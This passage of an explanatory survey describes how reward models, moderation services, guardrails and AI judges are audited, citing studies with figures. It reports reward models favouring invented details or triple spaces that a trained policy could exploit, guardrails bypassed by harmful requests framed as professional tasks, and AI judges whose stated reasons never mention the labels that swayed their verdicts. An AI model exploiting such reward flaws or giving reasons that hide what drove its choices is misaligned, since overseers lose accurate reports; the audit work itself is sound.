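where the variance is an average over the training prompts. In the example, the variance is 1,600 times smaller for the second reward model, which raises this minimum about twelvefold. Multiplying all the scores by a constant would raise the variance, so comparisons make sense only after putting reward models on a common scale. On such a scale, a reward model can still have low variance for a particular policy if it makes its sharp distinctions among answers that the policy hardly ever gives.

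In their main experiment, the researchers used a strong public reward model in place of human judgment. They trained five weaker reward models to imitate it, and made a sixth that ranked all answers perfectly but gave them similar scores. They then used each of the six to train a policy with 2.8 billion parameters. The perfectly accurate reward model produced slower improvement than less accurate ones, which ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own answers correctly. After one pass through the data, improvement in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.51 with accuracy on ready-made answers from a public dataset. A measure that combined variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. With so few reward models, these correlations are rough, and the negative correlation for accuracy is partly due to the artificial sixth model.

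Early in training, one of the imperfect reward models worked better than the true reward because its scores for the policy's answers varied more. With longer training, imperfect reward models stopped helping sooner than the true reward did, and training on them could lower the true reward. High variance also doesn't help if the reward model is inaccurate. Among four public reward models, training on the one with the highest variance for every policy tested produced the largest rise in that model's own score, but no matching rise in true reward. Which of the four worked best also depended on the policy.

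Best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it. This fits the strong correlation that Malik and colleagues found. If a reward model is meant for training, an auditor needs to measure its accuracy and the spread of its scores on answers from the policy it will train, and a public leaderboard cannot provide either measurement.

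### An audit of five moderation services

Auditing a safety classifier requires at least two error rates, because false alarms and misses hurt different people. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) measured both for five commercial services that websites use to screen posts. They sent about five million queries between March and August 2024, using four labelled datasets. Civil Comments contains fairly long comments with explicit abuse, and HateXplain contains short explicit posts. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) and ToxiGen focus on implicit hate, which uses stereotypes or insinuation instead of slurs. Language models wrote much of ToxiGen.

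Each cell below gives the percentage of harmless texts that a service flagged, followed by the percentage of hateful texts that it missed:

| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 8 / 8 | 44 / 20 | 13 / 25 | 7 / 52 |
| Google Natural Language | 58 / 2 | 77 / 4 | 50 / 22 | 39 / 36 |
| Azure Content Moderator (Microsoft) | 20 / 28 | 61 / 10 | 32 / 42 | 16 / 64 |
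| OpenAI moderation | 17 / 26 | 41 / 9 | 9 / 53 | 6 / 33 |
| Perspective (Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary) | 3 / 21 | 42 / 21 | 22 / 55 | 1 / 75 |

The 33% miss rate given for OpenAI on ToxiGen is probably a mistake. Half the texts in that test were hateful, so the 70.3% accuracy that Hartmann and colleagues report implies a miss rate of about 54%.

The results for one service vary so much between datasets that a single accuracy figure would be misleading. Jigsaw's documentation reports an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99 for Perspective. The AUC is the probability that a random hateful text scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Hartmann and colleagues also found an AUC of 0.97 on Civil Comments, which Jigsaw published, but only 0.70 to 0.83 on the other three datasets.

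Some errors come from the threshold rather than the scores. On ToxiGen, Perspective ranked hateful texts above harmless ones 83% of the time, yet it missed three quarters of the hateful ones because their scores fell below the threshold. A lower threshold would have caught many of these. Most providers gave customers little guidance on how to choose a threshold.

Performance also depended on which group a text was about. To compare groups, Hartmann and colleagues mixed each group's texts in equal parts with texts from the whole dataset and computed the AUC. The services were generally most accurate on texts about women, and some of their least accurate results were on texts about LGBTQIA+ people, Jews and disabled people. On ToxiGen, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jews, although half were harmless. Most services missed an unusually large share of hate against disabled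 people.

Such differences don't prove that a classifier treats groups differently, since one group's examples may be harder to classify. So the researchers also changed only one term in a sentence, replacing a term for a minority with one for the corresponding majority. Across 25,738 template sentences and 9,190 sentences adapted from real posts, most minority terms raised the score. On a scale from 0 to 1, the word "gay" raised it by 0.24 on average, compared with 0.05 for "LGBTQ+". Terms for Latinx people mostly lowered it, and OpenAI's service showed the least bias overall. The training data may explain much of the bias. In HateXplain, 85% of the sentences that contained neutral terms for minorities were labelled as hate, so a classifier could do well on similar data by reacting to the term alone. Auditors run similar paired tests on reward models.

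In another experiment, the researchers looked for the words behind each error using SHAP, a technique that hides words in many combinations to work out how much each one contributes to the score. Terms such as "gay" and "Muslim" were among the main causes of false alarms, while cheerful words such as "lucky" and "brave" helped hateful texts get through. Two of the researchers then read 928 false alarms and 1,086 misses. Depending on the service, implicit hate made up 19% to 28% of the misses, and 6% to 27% of the false alarms were neutral sentences that merely mentioned a group. Another 6% to 9% of false alarms were counter-speech, in which people answer hate and often repeat its vocabulary, so a service that blocks such texts silences people who are objecting to abuse.

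Much of the audit now describes systems that are being retired. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will close after December 31, 2026. Microsoft will retire Azure Content Moderator on March 15, 2027 and replace it with Azure AI Content Safety. OpenAI lists a version of its older text-only moderation model as deprecated, and its current moderation guide describes a newer model that also accepts images. Amazon Comprehend still runs, and AWS's developer guide still documents its detection of toxic text. Amazon no longer offers new customers a separate Comprehend feature that checks prompts, and AWS's *Amazon Comprehend feature availability change* directs them to Bedrock Guardrails. It is unclear whether Google has changed its service since 2024. The loss of Perspective also affects researchers, who have long used its scores to measure the toxicity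 of online communities and language models. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons from the closure for this kind of measurement.

The replacements have had at least one large labelled test. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, turned more than 150 policy documents from eight fields into over 100,000 examples, and ran 19 guardrails on them. This is the share of rule-breaking examples that four of the guardrails caught:

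| Guardrail | Messaging platforms | Finance | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure AI Content Safety | 13% | 0% | 2% |
| OpenAI's newer moderation model | 15% | 9% | 47% |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 28% | 53% | 80% |
| Granite Guardian 3B (IBM) | 82% | 86% | 90% |

Part of the difference arises because the services are designed to detect different things. A service that looks for hate, violence and sexual content will let through a question about insider trading, and its makers would not call that an error. The low figures for messaging platforms are harder to excuse. But language models wrote the examples, so the percentages may be different for real messages.

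### Familiar prompts and new ones

A labelled test can also overstate a classifier's accuracy if its developers trained it on the test's questions or similar ones. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guardrail models for this effect on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Many of the new prompts placed a harmful request in a plausible professional setting, such as business or research. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate model overall, got 91.0% of the public prompts right but only 33.8% of the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's accuracy fell only from 56.2% to 49.7%, and Young concludes that it generalises best.

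The comparison isn't quite fair, because the two sets contain different mixtures. Harmless prompts make up 500 of the 1,300 public prompts but only 10 of the 145 new ones. A guardrail that approves nearly everything gets most of the harmless prompts right, so its accuracy falls on the new set even if it catches the same share of harmful prompts. Young's overall figures are detailed enough to work out that share separately. The ranges cover every possible result on the ten harmless new prompts:

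| Guardrail | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

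The drop is real and very large for the three strongest guardrails. LlamaGuard-3-8B caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets, so nearly all of its apparent 26-point drop comes from the change in the mix of prompts.

Even the real drops may have occurred either because the guardrails had memorised public prompts or because the new prompts were harder. Young based the new prompts on attack styles that seemed likely to work, and acknowledges that the results cannot prove contamination. Either way, a developer who expects attackers to try something new would be unwise to rely on the 91%.

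In Young's test, two guardrails also sometimes answered the prompt instead of classifying it, which a simple count of right and wrong verdicts would hide. They did this in 13.6% and 11.1% of their responses, and some of those answers contained the harmful material that the guardrail was supposed to block. Across seven instruction templates, the accuracy of ShieldGemma-2B ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%, while that of Qwen3Guard-8B varied by only one point. An audit of a guardrail built on a language model therefore applies to a particular template as well as a particular model.

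### When harm is rare

Most labelled tests contain far more harmful examples than real traffic does. This makes misses easier to measure, but it also makes a classifier's flags look much more trustworthy than they will be in use. Suppose that one in 10,000 messages to a chatbot is harmful, and that a classifier flags 95% of harmful messages and 0.05% of harmless ones. In a million messages there are 100 harmful ones, of which it flags 95. It also flags about 500 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 95 of its 595 flags, or 16%, are right. In general,

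share of flags that are right = d·p / (d·p + f·(1 − p))

where p is the share of harmful messages, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. On a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages, more than 99.9% of the same classifier's flags would be right.

Catching all 100 harmful messages would raise the share of flags that are right only from 16% to 17%, while halving the false-alarm rate would raise it to 28%. The error rates in the moderation audit are much higher than those in this example. Amazon's service did best on Civil Comments, where about 92% of its flags were right. If only one comment in 100 were hateful, 11% of its flags would be right at the same error rates. Many people who complain about deployed biology classifiers could therefore be harmless users, even if the classifiers have low false-alarm rates.

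Low miss rates are hard to establish because an auditor needs so many harmful examples. If a classifier's true miss rate is m, it will catch all of 300 independent examples with probability

(1 − m)^300

If a classifier's miss rate is 1%, the chance of finding no misses in 300 examples is about 5%. An auditor who finds none can therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, a miss rate much above 1%, but not one just below it. After n examples without a miss, the upper limit is approximately 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 examples. The examples also need to be varied, because 300 variations on ten basic requests provide much less information than 300 unrelated requests.

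If one message in 10,000 is harmful, auditors would have to label about three million messages from real traffic to find 300 harmful ones. They therefore write harmful examples or collect them from earlier incidents. The limit of 1% then applies only to requests like those examples, and Young's results suggest it may mean little for a new style of attack.

### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

Developers often report the percentage of a model's answers that an AI judge passes. That percentage mixes the quality of the answers with the judge's own errors. A small set of human labels makes it possible to separate the two, much as epidemiologists correct the results of an imperfect medical test. Two figures are needed, both of which treat a good answer as the positive outcome: the sensitivity is the share of good answers that the judge passes, and the specificity is the share of bad answers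 that it fails. Then

true pass rate = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 passes 70% of answers, the true share of good answers is 0.5/0.7, or about 71%. The correction is small because the judge's errors nearly cancel. If 714 of 1,000 answers are good, the judge wrongly fails 71 and wrongly passes 57. If the same judge had passed 50% of the answers, the true share would have been about 43%.

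An imperfect judge also makes models look more alike. Suppose one model gives good answers 60% of the time and another 70%. This judge would pass 62% of the first model's answers and 69% of the second's, shrinking the gap from 10 points to 7.

The accuracy of the corrected figure depends on the accuracy of the two error rates. If the specificity of 0.8 was measured on 100 bad answers, its margin of error is about 8 points either way, and that uncertainty alone means the true pass rate could be anywhere from 68% to 74%. The correction also assumes that the judge makes the same mistakes on new answers as on the labelled ones. A judge that favours one model's style would pass more of that model's bad answers, so a correction using a specificity measured on other models would give the wrong result.

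### Whose labels count

All these calculations treat the labels as correct, but people often disagree about them. The two researchers in the moderation audit practised together, then each coded the same sample of errors. Their agreement was about 0.6, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also disputed some of the datasets' labels. They judged 13% of Perspective's sampled false alarms to be hateful and couldn't decide on another 11%.

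Wrong labels matter most when the error rate under study is small. If 50 of 10,000 messages labelled harmless are actually harmful, a classifier that flags 95% of harmful messages and 0.05% of harmless ones will flag about 47 of the 50 and 5 of the rest. The auditor will record a false-alarm rate of 0.52%, about ten times the true rate, because most of the recorded false alarms are harmful messages that the classifier correctly flagged.

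Test makers often leave out examples whose labels are disputed. Hartmann and colleagues used only texts on which at least three annotators agreed, and RewardBench 2 required two models to agree on its factuality labels. This makes the labels more reliable but leaves the test with few of the borderline cases that moderators argue about. Taking a majority vote keeps those cases but hides the disagreement. If 60% of annotators call a post hateful, a classifier that flags it is scored as correct, even though the other 40% would call the flag a false alarm.

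The minority may also be the same people every time. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven open reward models with the answers that different groups of Americans gave in opinion surveys. Each model scored every possible answer to a question, and Elle converted the scores into percentages. Agreement with a group depends on how much of the model's distribution would have to move, and how far along the scale of answers, to match the group's. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 for "agree", "unsure" and "disagree" become 67%, 24% and 9%. If a group split 30%, 40% and 30%, the agreement would be 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match.

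Overall agreement with people depended mostly on which reward model was used. In a second dataset, of conversations with chatbots, agreement with all participants ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. These absolute figures are hard to interpret because a reward model that gives every answer nearly the same score produces an almost even distribution, which can look like agreement with a divided public.

The order of the groups is more informative. In the survey data, the seven reward models tended to rank the 60 groups similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. They agreed most about income groups (0.91) and hardly at all about citizenship (0.05). The models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. Shared biases like these make agreement between reward models weak evidence. Elle collected most of the data in late 2024, so newer reward models may favour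 other groups.

Elle also tried to change how closely reward models matched a group by describing the group in the prompt, or by telling the model to answer as a member of it. The effects were small, and most reward models matched the target group better without the extra text. A developer who wants a reward model to reflect a particular group will probably have to train it on that group's preferences, and an auditor will need labels from the same group to check the result.

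## Changing one feature of an answer and watching the reward

A labelled test measures how often a reward model ranks answers wrongly, but not which features of the answers cause the errors. If an auditor suspects a particular feature, such as a confident tone, comparing the average scores of confident and hedged answers in a dataset can easily mislead them. If the confident answers also contain fewer typos, the auditor may blame tone for a difference caused by spelling.

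A paired test is a controlled experiment that avoids this problem. The auditor takes an answer, rewrites it to add or remove one feature, leaves everything else alone and scores both versions. Hartmann and colleagues did this with single words when they swapped terms for minorities and majorities. For features such as tone or invented detail, auditors have a language model do the rewriting. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, define the bias strength of a reward model towards a feature A as the average change in score:

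R(A) = average of [r(answer with A) − r(answer without A)]

A positive value is not yet an error, since a good reward model should score accurate answers higher. As a reference, Wang and colleagues use an AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and define J(A) as the share of pairs in which it prefers the version with the feature, counting a tie as half. A feature is a bias if the reward model favours it and the judge does not:

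R(A) > 0 and J(A) < 0.5

Suppose that adding a stock phrase changes a reward model's scores for four answers by +2, +1, +1 and −1, and that the judge prefers the new version of only one answer. Then R(A) is 0.75 and J(A) is 0.25, so the phrase counts as a bias, although four pairs are far too few to rule out chance.

### Letting a language model propose the features

An auditor has to think of a feature before testing it. Wang and colleagues automated this step and tried their method on Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, an open reward model that led the RewardBench 2 ranking at the time. They wrote 20 topics, from Python debugging to requests to confirm a conspiracy theory, and had language models write prompts for each. Six open models then answered the prompts, and the reward model scored the answers.

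Next, a language model was given several answers to the same prompt, together with their scores, and proposed features that might explain the differences. The researchers reversed the scores they showed it, so the answers with the highest rewards appeared to be the worst. This encouraged the language model to look for flaws in those answers. The researchers didn't mention reward model biases in the instructions, because they wanted to avoid getting a list of biases already in the literature.

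The search started with 64 candidate features per topic and ran for five rounds. In each round, GPT-5 mini added the features to answers, and the reward model and the judge compared the versions. The search kept the features that best combined high R(A) with low J(A), and a language model wrote four variations on each for the next round.

The survivors then faced new prompts and two more rewriters, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast. When researchers test many features, some will look significant by luck. Wang and colleagues therefore multiplied each p-value (the chance of so strong a result if the feature had no effect) by the number of features tested, which is known as a Bonferroni correction. After they had removed duplicates and harmless features by hand, 17 candidates from 7 topics remained. In a final test on unseen prompts, a candidate passed only if the evidence held for at least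 two of the three rewriters, both for the reward model and for the judge. Ten passed. The table shows five of them and two that failed, with results for GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast in that order:

| Added feature | Topic | Change in reward | Judge preferred it | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triple spaces between words | Political opinions | +1.27 / +1.20 / +1.00 | 2% / 2% / 2% | Yes |
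| Uncited quotation from a named official or agency | Made-up events | +1.29 / +1.24 / +1.10 | 18% / 14% / 8% | Yes |
| Claim to learn continuously | AI consciousness | +0.84 / +0.95 / +0.57 | 12% / 11% / 12% | Yes |
| Advice to see a mental health professional if distressed | Conspiracy theories | +2.80 / +3.20 / +2.46 | 21% / 26% / 17% | Yes |
| Common mistakes that get people caught | Unethical behaviour | +1.87 / +1.57 / +0.12 | 23% / 57% / 21% | Yes |
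| "Hope this helps!" at the end | Python debugging | +0.96 / +0.93 / +0.88 | 50% / 50% / 50% | No |
| Long bullets instead of short ones | TikTok ideas | +6.37 / +0.27 / +0.99 | 33% / 18% / 27% | No |

The only reason "Hope this helps!" did not count as a confirmed bias is that the judge showed no preference for or against it. A policy trained on this reward model could still learn to end every coding answer that way, so a developer might want to see such features as well as the confirmed biases.

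The uncited quotations led the researchers to test a broader feature, which they wrote by hand: specific but false details about an event that never happened. Adding these details raised the reward by 2.52 on average, but the judge preferred the result in only 15.6% of pairs. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, a gap of 2.52 corresponds to a prediction that 93% of people would choose the answer with the invented details. Wang and colleagues speculate that rewards like this may be one reason training on human preferences can make language models more convincing without making them more accurate.

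### How the search arrived at triple spaces

The most surprising result began with a single typo in one of the sampled answers. The language model proposed typos as a feature, and later rounds changed the idea step by step:

| Step | Feature | Change in reward | Judge preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typographical errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0% |
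| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

The first two features lowered the reward, so a search that kept only features that raised the reward would have dropped this line at the start. This search kept it because it also gave credit for features that the judge rejected. The figures in the table come from small batches. On the final test set, triple spaces raised the reward by about 1.2, which corresponds to predicting that three quarters of people would prefer them.

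That result applies to questions about politics. When Wang and colleagues tested triple spaces on all 20 topics, the effect ranged from −3.68 for workplace emails to +2.37 for conspiracy theories. It was positive for 13 topics and negative for 7, and averaged 0.07. An auditor who pooled the topics would probably have concluded that spacing doesn't affect the reward. Lists similarly had no measurable effect on a broad mixture of prompts (+0.02) but raised the reward by 2.30 when users asked for a how-to guide.

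Searching each topic separately guards against this kind of averaging, but it also makes each finding specific to a topic. Language models wrote the prompts, so real users' questions may produce different effects.

### When a rewrite changes more than one thing

A paired test can mislead if the rewriter changes anything besides the chosen feature. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) noticed in *RATE* that GPT-4o corrects typos even when told to change nothing else. To measure how much this distorts the test's results, they chose a feature that should not affect the reward, whether a film review starts with a vowel, and added typos only to the reviews that did.

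One of these reviews scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant but also fixed its typos, and the score rose to −5.6. In an ordinary paired test, starting with a vowel would appear to lower the score by 2 points. Reber and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o rewrite the review a second time to start with a vowel again, and this version also scored −5.6. Both rewrites are free of typos, so comparing them gives the correct effect of zero.

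Across the whole dataset, the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero as the researchers added more typos, while the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero. The proof behind the method assumes that the rewriter's side effects are the same in both directions, and that their effect on the score adds to that of the feature. Typo correction fits these assumptions well, but length often doesn't, because adding detail lengthens an answer and removing detail shortens it, so a difference in length remains after two rewrites.

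When Reber and colleagues applied the correction to real reward models, they found much smaller effects of length than a plain comparison of long and short answers suggests. They concluded that much of the apparent bias towards length may come from poor measurement. But Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, still found problems with length and overconfidence in five strong reward models.

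To save money, Wang and colleagues used the original answer as the version without the feature instead of rewriting twice. This is the design that went wrong in the typo experiment. As safeguards, they told the rewriters to keep the original's length, tone and even its mistakes, and they used models from three companies, hoping that their side effects would differ. GPT-5 mini also graded a sample of pairs for unnecessary changes, and at least 95% of each rewriter's pairs scored 9 or 10 out of 10.

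Some side effects still seem to have affected the results. Averaged over the 17 candidates, the reward rose by 2.0 with GPT-5 mini's rewrites, 1.3 with Claude Haiku's and 0.8 with Grok's. GPT-5 mini was the only rewriter used during the search, so the search may have selected features partly because the way GPT-5 mini added them raised the reward. The clearest case is the long bullets for TikTok ideas, which were removed by the rule requiring two rewriters.

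Using several rewriters doesn't help with side effects that they all share. In the published examples, many of the original answers are short, one-sentence refusals. Adding advice about mental health to a five-word refusal more than triples its length. The reward may rise because of the advice, or because almost any addition improves a bare refusal. Adding a different harmless sentence of the same length and comparing the rewards could distinguish the two explanations.

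Testing a feature in both directions is a stricter check. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts with two answers that a reward model scores differently and asks a language model which features explain the gap. It then adds each feature to the low-scoring answer and removes it from the high-scoring one. A feature passes if adding it raises the reward and removing it lowers the reward. Features proposed by GPT-4o passed only 35% to 38% of the time, depending on the reward model. If each rewrite moved the score up or down at random, 25% would pass.

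He and colleagues also trained smaller language models to propose features, using the results of these tests as feedback. The share that passed rose to between 38% and 48%. More than half of the explanations still failed, so an auditor shouldn't trust a plausible explanation of a score without testing it.

### An AI judge as the reference

The other condition for a bias depends on the judge. Wang and colleagues expect the choice of judge to matter little if the judge is capable enough. They checked the candidates by hand and published randomly chosen pairs so readers could check whether the rewrites were worse.

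Triple spaces are clearly a flaw, but it is more debatable whether an answer to a worried conspiracy theorist should mention mental health support, so the judge's 17% to 26% may partly reflect the preferences of one company's model. Its verdict can also depend on the wording: it preferred answers that listed common mistakes in 57% of pairs when Claude Haiku wrote them, but in only about 22% when the other two models did. An auditor could rely less on the judge by having people label a sample of pairs for every candidate. The judge is itself a scorer, so auditors can also run paired tests on it, for example by adding a cue and checking whether its verdict changes.

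### Biases that the search misses

Wang and colleagues estimated what their search overlooks by planting biases and checking whether the language model proposed them. They used three features that a simple program can detect: section headings, lists, and opening words such as "Sure". When an answer contained the planted feature, they added a fixed amount to its reward and subtracted the same amount from the score that stood in for the judge's opinion. They also added random noise to both numbers to represent everything else that affects a score.

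The language model often proposed the right feature even when the noise was much larger than the planted effect. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the language model does not propose only features that separate high-scoring answers from low-scoring ones. It may simply list noticeable features, such as headings. How often the feature appeared mattered more than the noise. The language model did best when a good share of the sampled answers had the feature and a good share did not, and it cannot propose a feature from samples that don't contain it.

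Each point in these results comes from ten trials, and even ten successes would be compatible with a true success rate of 72%. The test also covers only the first step of the search. Later rounds can reach features that no sampled answer contained, as they did with triple spaces. In a comparison of three searches with 320 features each, the one with the most rounds found the most and strongest biases, but the researchers ran each version only once. The full search found confirmed or near-confirmed biases in only 7 of 20 topics, so finding nothing in the other 13 is weak evidence that those topics are free of them.

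### Ten everyday changes

An auditor can also skip the search and test many reward models on a fixed list of changes. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 reward models on ten changes that are likely to occur in ordinary use. It started from labelled pairs of better and worse answers, and measured how confidently each reward model preferred the better one before and after each change. Because the pairs are already labelled, the method needs no AI judge.

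Confidence here is the Bradley–Terry probability that the better answer is preferred. If a change shrinks the gap in scores from 2 to 0.5, confidence falls from 88% to 62%. An accuracy test would miss this drop because the better answer still scores higher.

For each pair, the auditor computes the loss of confidence Δ. The test then asks whether the average loss could be luck. If the change has no systematic effect, a loss of 0.1 on some pair could just as easily have been a gain of 0.1. The auditor therefore flips the sign of each Δ at random, recomputes the test statistic (the average loss relative to its margin of error), and repeats this B times. If c of the random versions do at least as well as the real data,

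p = (c + 1) / (B + 1)

With 999 repetitions and 4 such cases, p is 0.005. A tiny loss can be statistically significant in a large sample, so Zang and colleagues also report an effect size, the average loss divided by its standard deviation. A reward model fails only if the loss is both significant and larger than a margin the auditor chooses. To limit false alarms from testing ten changes at once, they use a correction that treats prompt changes and answer changes as separate groups.

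On chat questions, these are the numbers of reward models out of 26 with a significant loss:

| Change to the prompt | Affected | Change to the answers | Affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks or other emphasis | 2 | Longer, more detailed version | 4 |
| Extra spaces around punctuation | 3 | Markdown structure | 9 |
| Random username at the end | 12 | Synonyms for key words | 20 |
| Random web link at the end | 13 | Translation | 22 |
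| Typing errors | 11 | Translation, added detail and Markdown together | 11 |

Changes to the answers caused a significant loss in 66 of 130 tests, compared with 41 of 130 for changes to the prompt. Zang and colleagues suggest that reward models may have learned the wording and style of winning answers from their training data and rely on these more than on meaning. The test design probably contributes too, because a typo in the prompt leaves both answers unchanged, and any shift in score that they share cancels out of the gap between their scores. Translating or rewording the answers changes the texts that the reward model compares. A poor translation can also make the better answer less clearly better, in which case some loss of confidence is correct.

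The Skywork reward model with the triple-space bias lost confidence under six of the ten changes, most of all under translation (effect size 0.55) and synonyms (0.45). It became more confident when the answers were longer or used Markdown, but the test counts only losses of confidence as faults. Across all 26 reward models, the changes did much less damage on maths and code questions than on chat and safety questions, where the right answer is more a matter of judgment.

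To see whether these losses matter in training, Zang and colleagues picked five reward models that had done well in the audit and five that had done badly. With each, they trained one policy on clean data and another on data containing the kinds of changes used in the audit. GPT-5 then compared the two policies' answers, ignoring style. The worse a reward model had done in the audit, the less often the policy trained on changed data won, with a rank correlation of −0.88. Ten reward models are a small sample. Each policy was also compared only with the other policy trained using the same reward model, so the result shows how well a reward model handles messy data but doesn't show which one trains the best policy.

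### Image reward models

Paired tests also work on image reward models, which score how well a picture fits a prompt or how good it looks. Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, audited five widely used scorers with three collections of matched images, in which the people differ mainly in race or gender. Their reference is a principle instead of a judge: a measure of image quality should not depend on a person's race or gender. They fitted the scores to

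score ≈ β₀ + β₁ · race + β₂ · gender + β₃ · (race × gender)

If β₂ is clearly different from zero, the scorer treats otherwise similar images of men and women differently.

Two scorers trained on human preferences, HPS and ImageReward, ranked images of White people highest and images of Asian people lowest, even for unflattering prompts such as "dishonest", so the scores did not simply reflect a positive stereotype. VQAScore, which estimates whether an image matches its description, ranked White people highest for positive prompts but much lower for negative ones. Gender affected scores most when the prompt named an occupation. Scorers tended to give higher scores to images showing the gender that holds most of those jobs in the United States. Many also scored men higher for some jobs done mainly by women, but not the reverse.

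Changing only a person's race in a picture is harder than changing only the spacing in a sentence. Magid and colleagues acknowledge that their matched images also differ in details such as earrings, facial hair and background. They looked for patterns that appeared in all three image collections. Such patterns are unlikely to come from a quirk of one collection, but they could still come from a difference that all three share. The gender effect was weaker in images that showed a uniform or workplace, perhaps because the scorers could also use these to identify the occupation.

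In a separate experiment, the researchers adjusted images step by step to raise their scores. The prompts, such as "a photo of a doctor", mentioned neither race nor gender. As a control, they also optimised a measure of fine visual detail that had learned nothing from human preferences. This is the share of images of Asian, Black and Latino people that an automatic classifier labelled White afterwards, averaged over the three groups:

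| Score being raised | Labelled White afterwards |
|---|---|
| HPS | 89% |
| ImageReward | 76% |
| CLIP | 36% |
| PickScore | 21% |
| Aesthetic score | 20% |
| Control | 20% |

The control matters because the classifier makes mistakes and any optimisation alters an image somewhat. Compared with the control, optimising for PickScore or the aesthetic score caused almost no drift towards White faces, while optimising for HPS or ImageReward caused a great deal. When the researchers lowered the scores instead of raising them, the shares fell to 25% for HPS and 30% for ImageReward, which is evidence that the scorers caused the drift. But raising PickScore increased the share of images flagged as sexual by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

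## Testing whether AI judges admit what swayed them

Auditors can run paired tests on AI judges too, but judges also write reasons for their verdicts. If auditors could trust those reasons, audits would take much less work. An auditor who suspected a judge of favouring experts could read its reasons and count how often they mentioned expertise. Several recent experiments test whether this would work.

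### Swapping the labels

The basic test shows a judge the same two answers twice, with an irrelevant label attached to each, and swaps the labels the second time. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) used 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of simple explanations from Reddit, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a test of judgments about creative writing. After the two texts, the prompt added a sentence about each, for example that the first dated from 2025 and the second from 1950. A second run swapped the dates. The researchers invented these labels, so the labels carried no information about quality. The judge returned the number of the text it judged better and a brief reason.

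Two figures summarise the result. The verdict shift rate measures how far the choices follow the labels, and the cue acknowledgement rate is the share of reasons that mention them. Suppose a judge compares ten pairs. It picks the first answer in seven pairs when that answer has the label "new", and in four pairs after the swap. The verdict shift rate is

7/10 − 4/10 = 30%

The judge has written 20 reasons in the two runs. If one of them mentions the date, the acknowledgement rate is 1/20, or 5%.

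Marioriyad and colleagues define the shift rate as the share of verdicts that flip, but they calculate only the net movement. In the example, four pairs may have flipped towards the new answer and one towards the old, giving a net of three but a total of five flips. If three pairs had flipped each way, the rate would be zero. A rate near zero therefore shows that a judge has no overall preference for a label, but the label may still have changed individual verdicts. An advantage of the net figure is that random flips mostly cancel out.

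If a judge's stated reasons are honest, its acknowledgement rate should be at least half its shift rate. Honest reasons would not mention a label that made no difference, but when swapping the label flips a verdict, the label must have decided at least one of the pair's two verdicts. A shift of 30% means that at least 3 of every 10 pairs flipped, so honest reasons would mention the label in at least 3 of every 20 verdicts.

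### Labels that sway verdicts without a mention

*The Silent Judge* tested two judges, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. These are the shifts in percentage points:

| Judge | Texts | New over old | Human over AI | Human over unknown source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Answers | 30 | 4 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | Stories | 16 | 16 | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Answers | 16 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Stories | 4 | 22 | 6 |

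None of the reasons mentioned a label. For GPT-4o's 30-point shift, honest reasons would have mentioned one at least 15% of the time. The smallest shifts are weak evidence individually, because a shift of 4 can come from four flips, which would all go the same way by chance one time in eight. But all twelve shifts favour the expected label. On the ELI5 answers, GPT-4o also preferred a "human expert" to an unknown source by 18 points.

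The silence is less surprising given the prompt, which asked for the verdict first and the reason second. Language models write from left to right, so the reason could not have influenced the verdict. The prompt also asked why the chosen text was better, which invites comments on the text rather than its label. The result shows that reasons collected this way don't reveal the influence of labels, but we can't tell from it what a judge would write if asked directly about the date.

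Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, extended the experiment to six judges and six kinds of label: date, source, education, age, gender and ethnicity. They report an average shift of about 18% on the answers and 23% on the stories. The reasons mentioned the label 10% of the time for answers and 2% for stories. The averages conceal very different cases:

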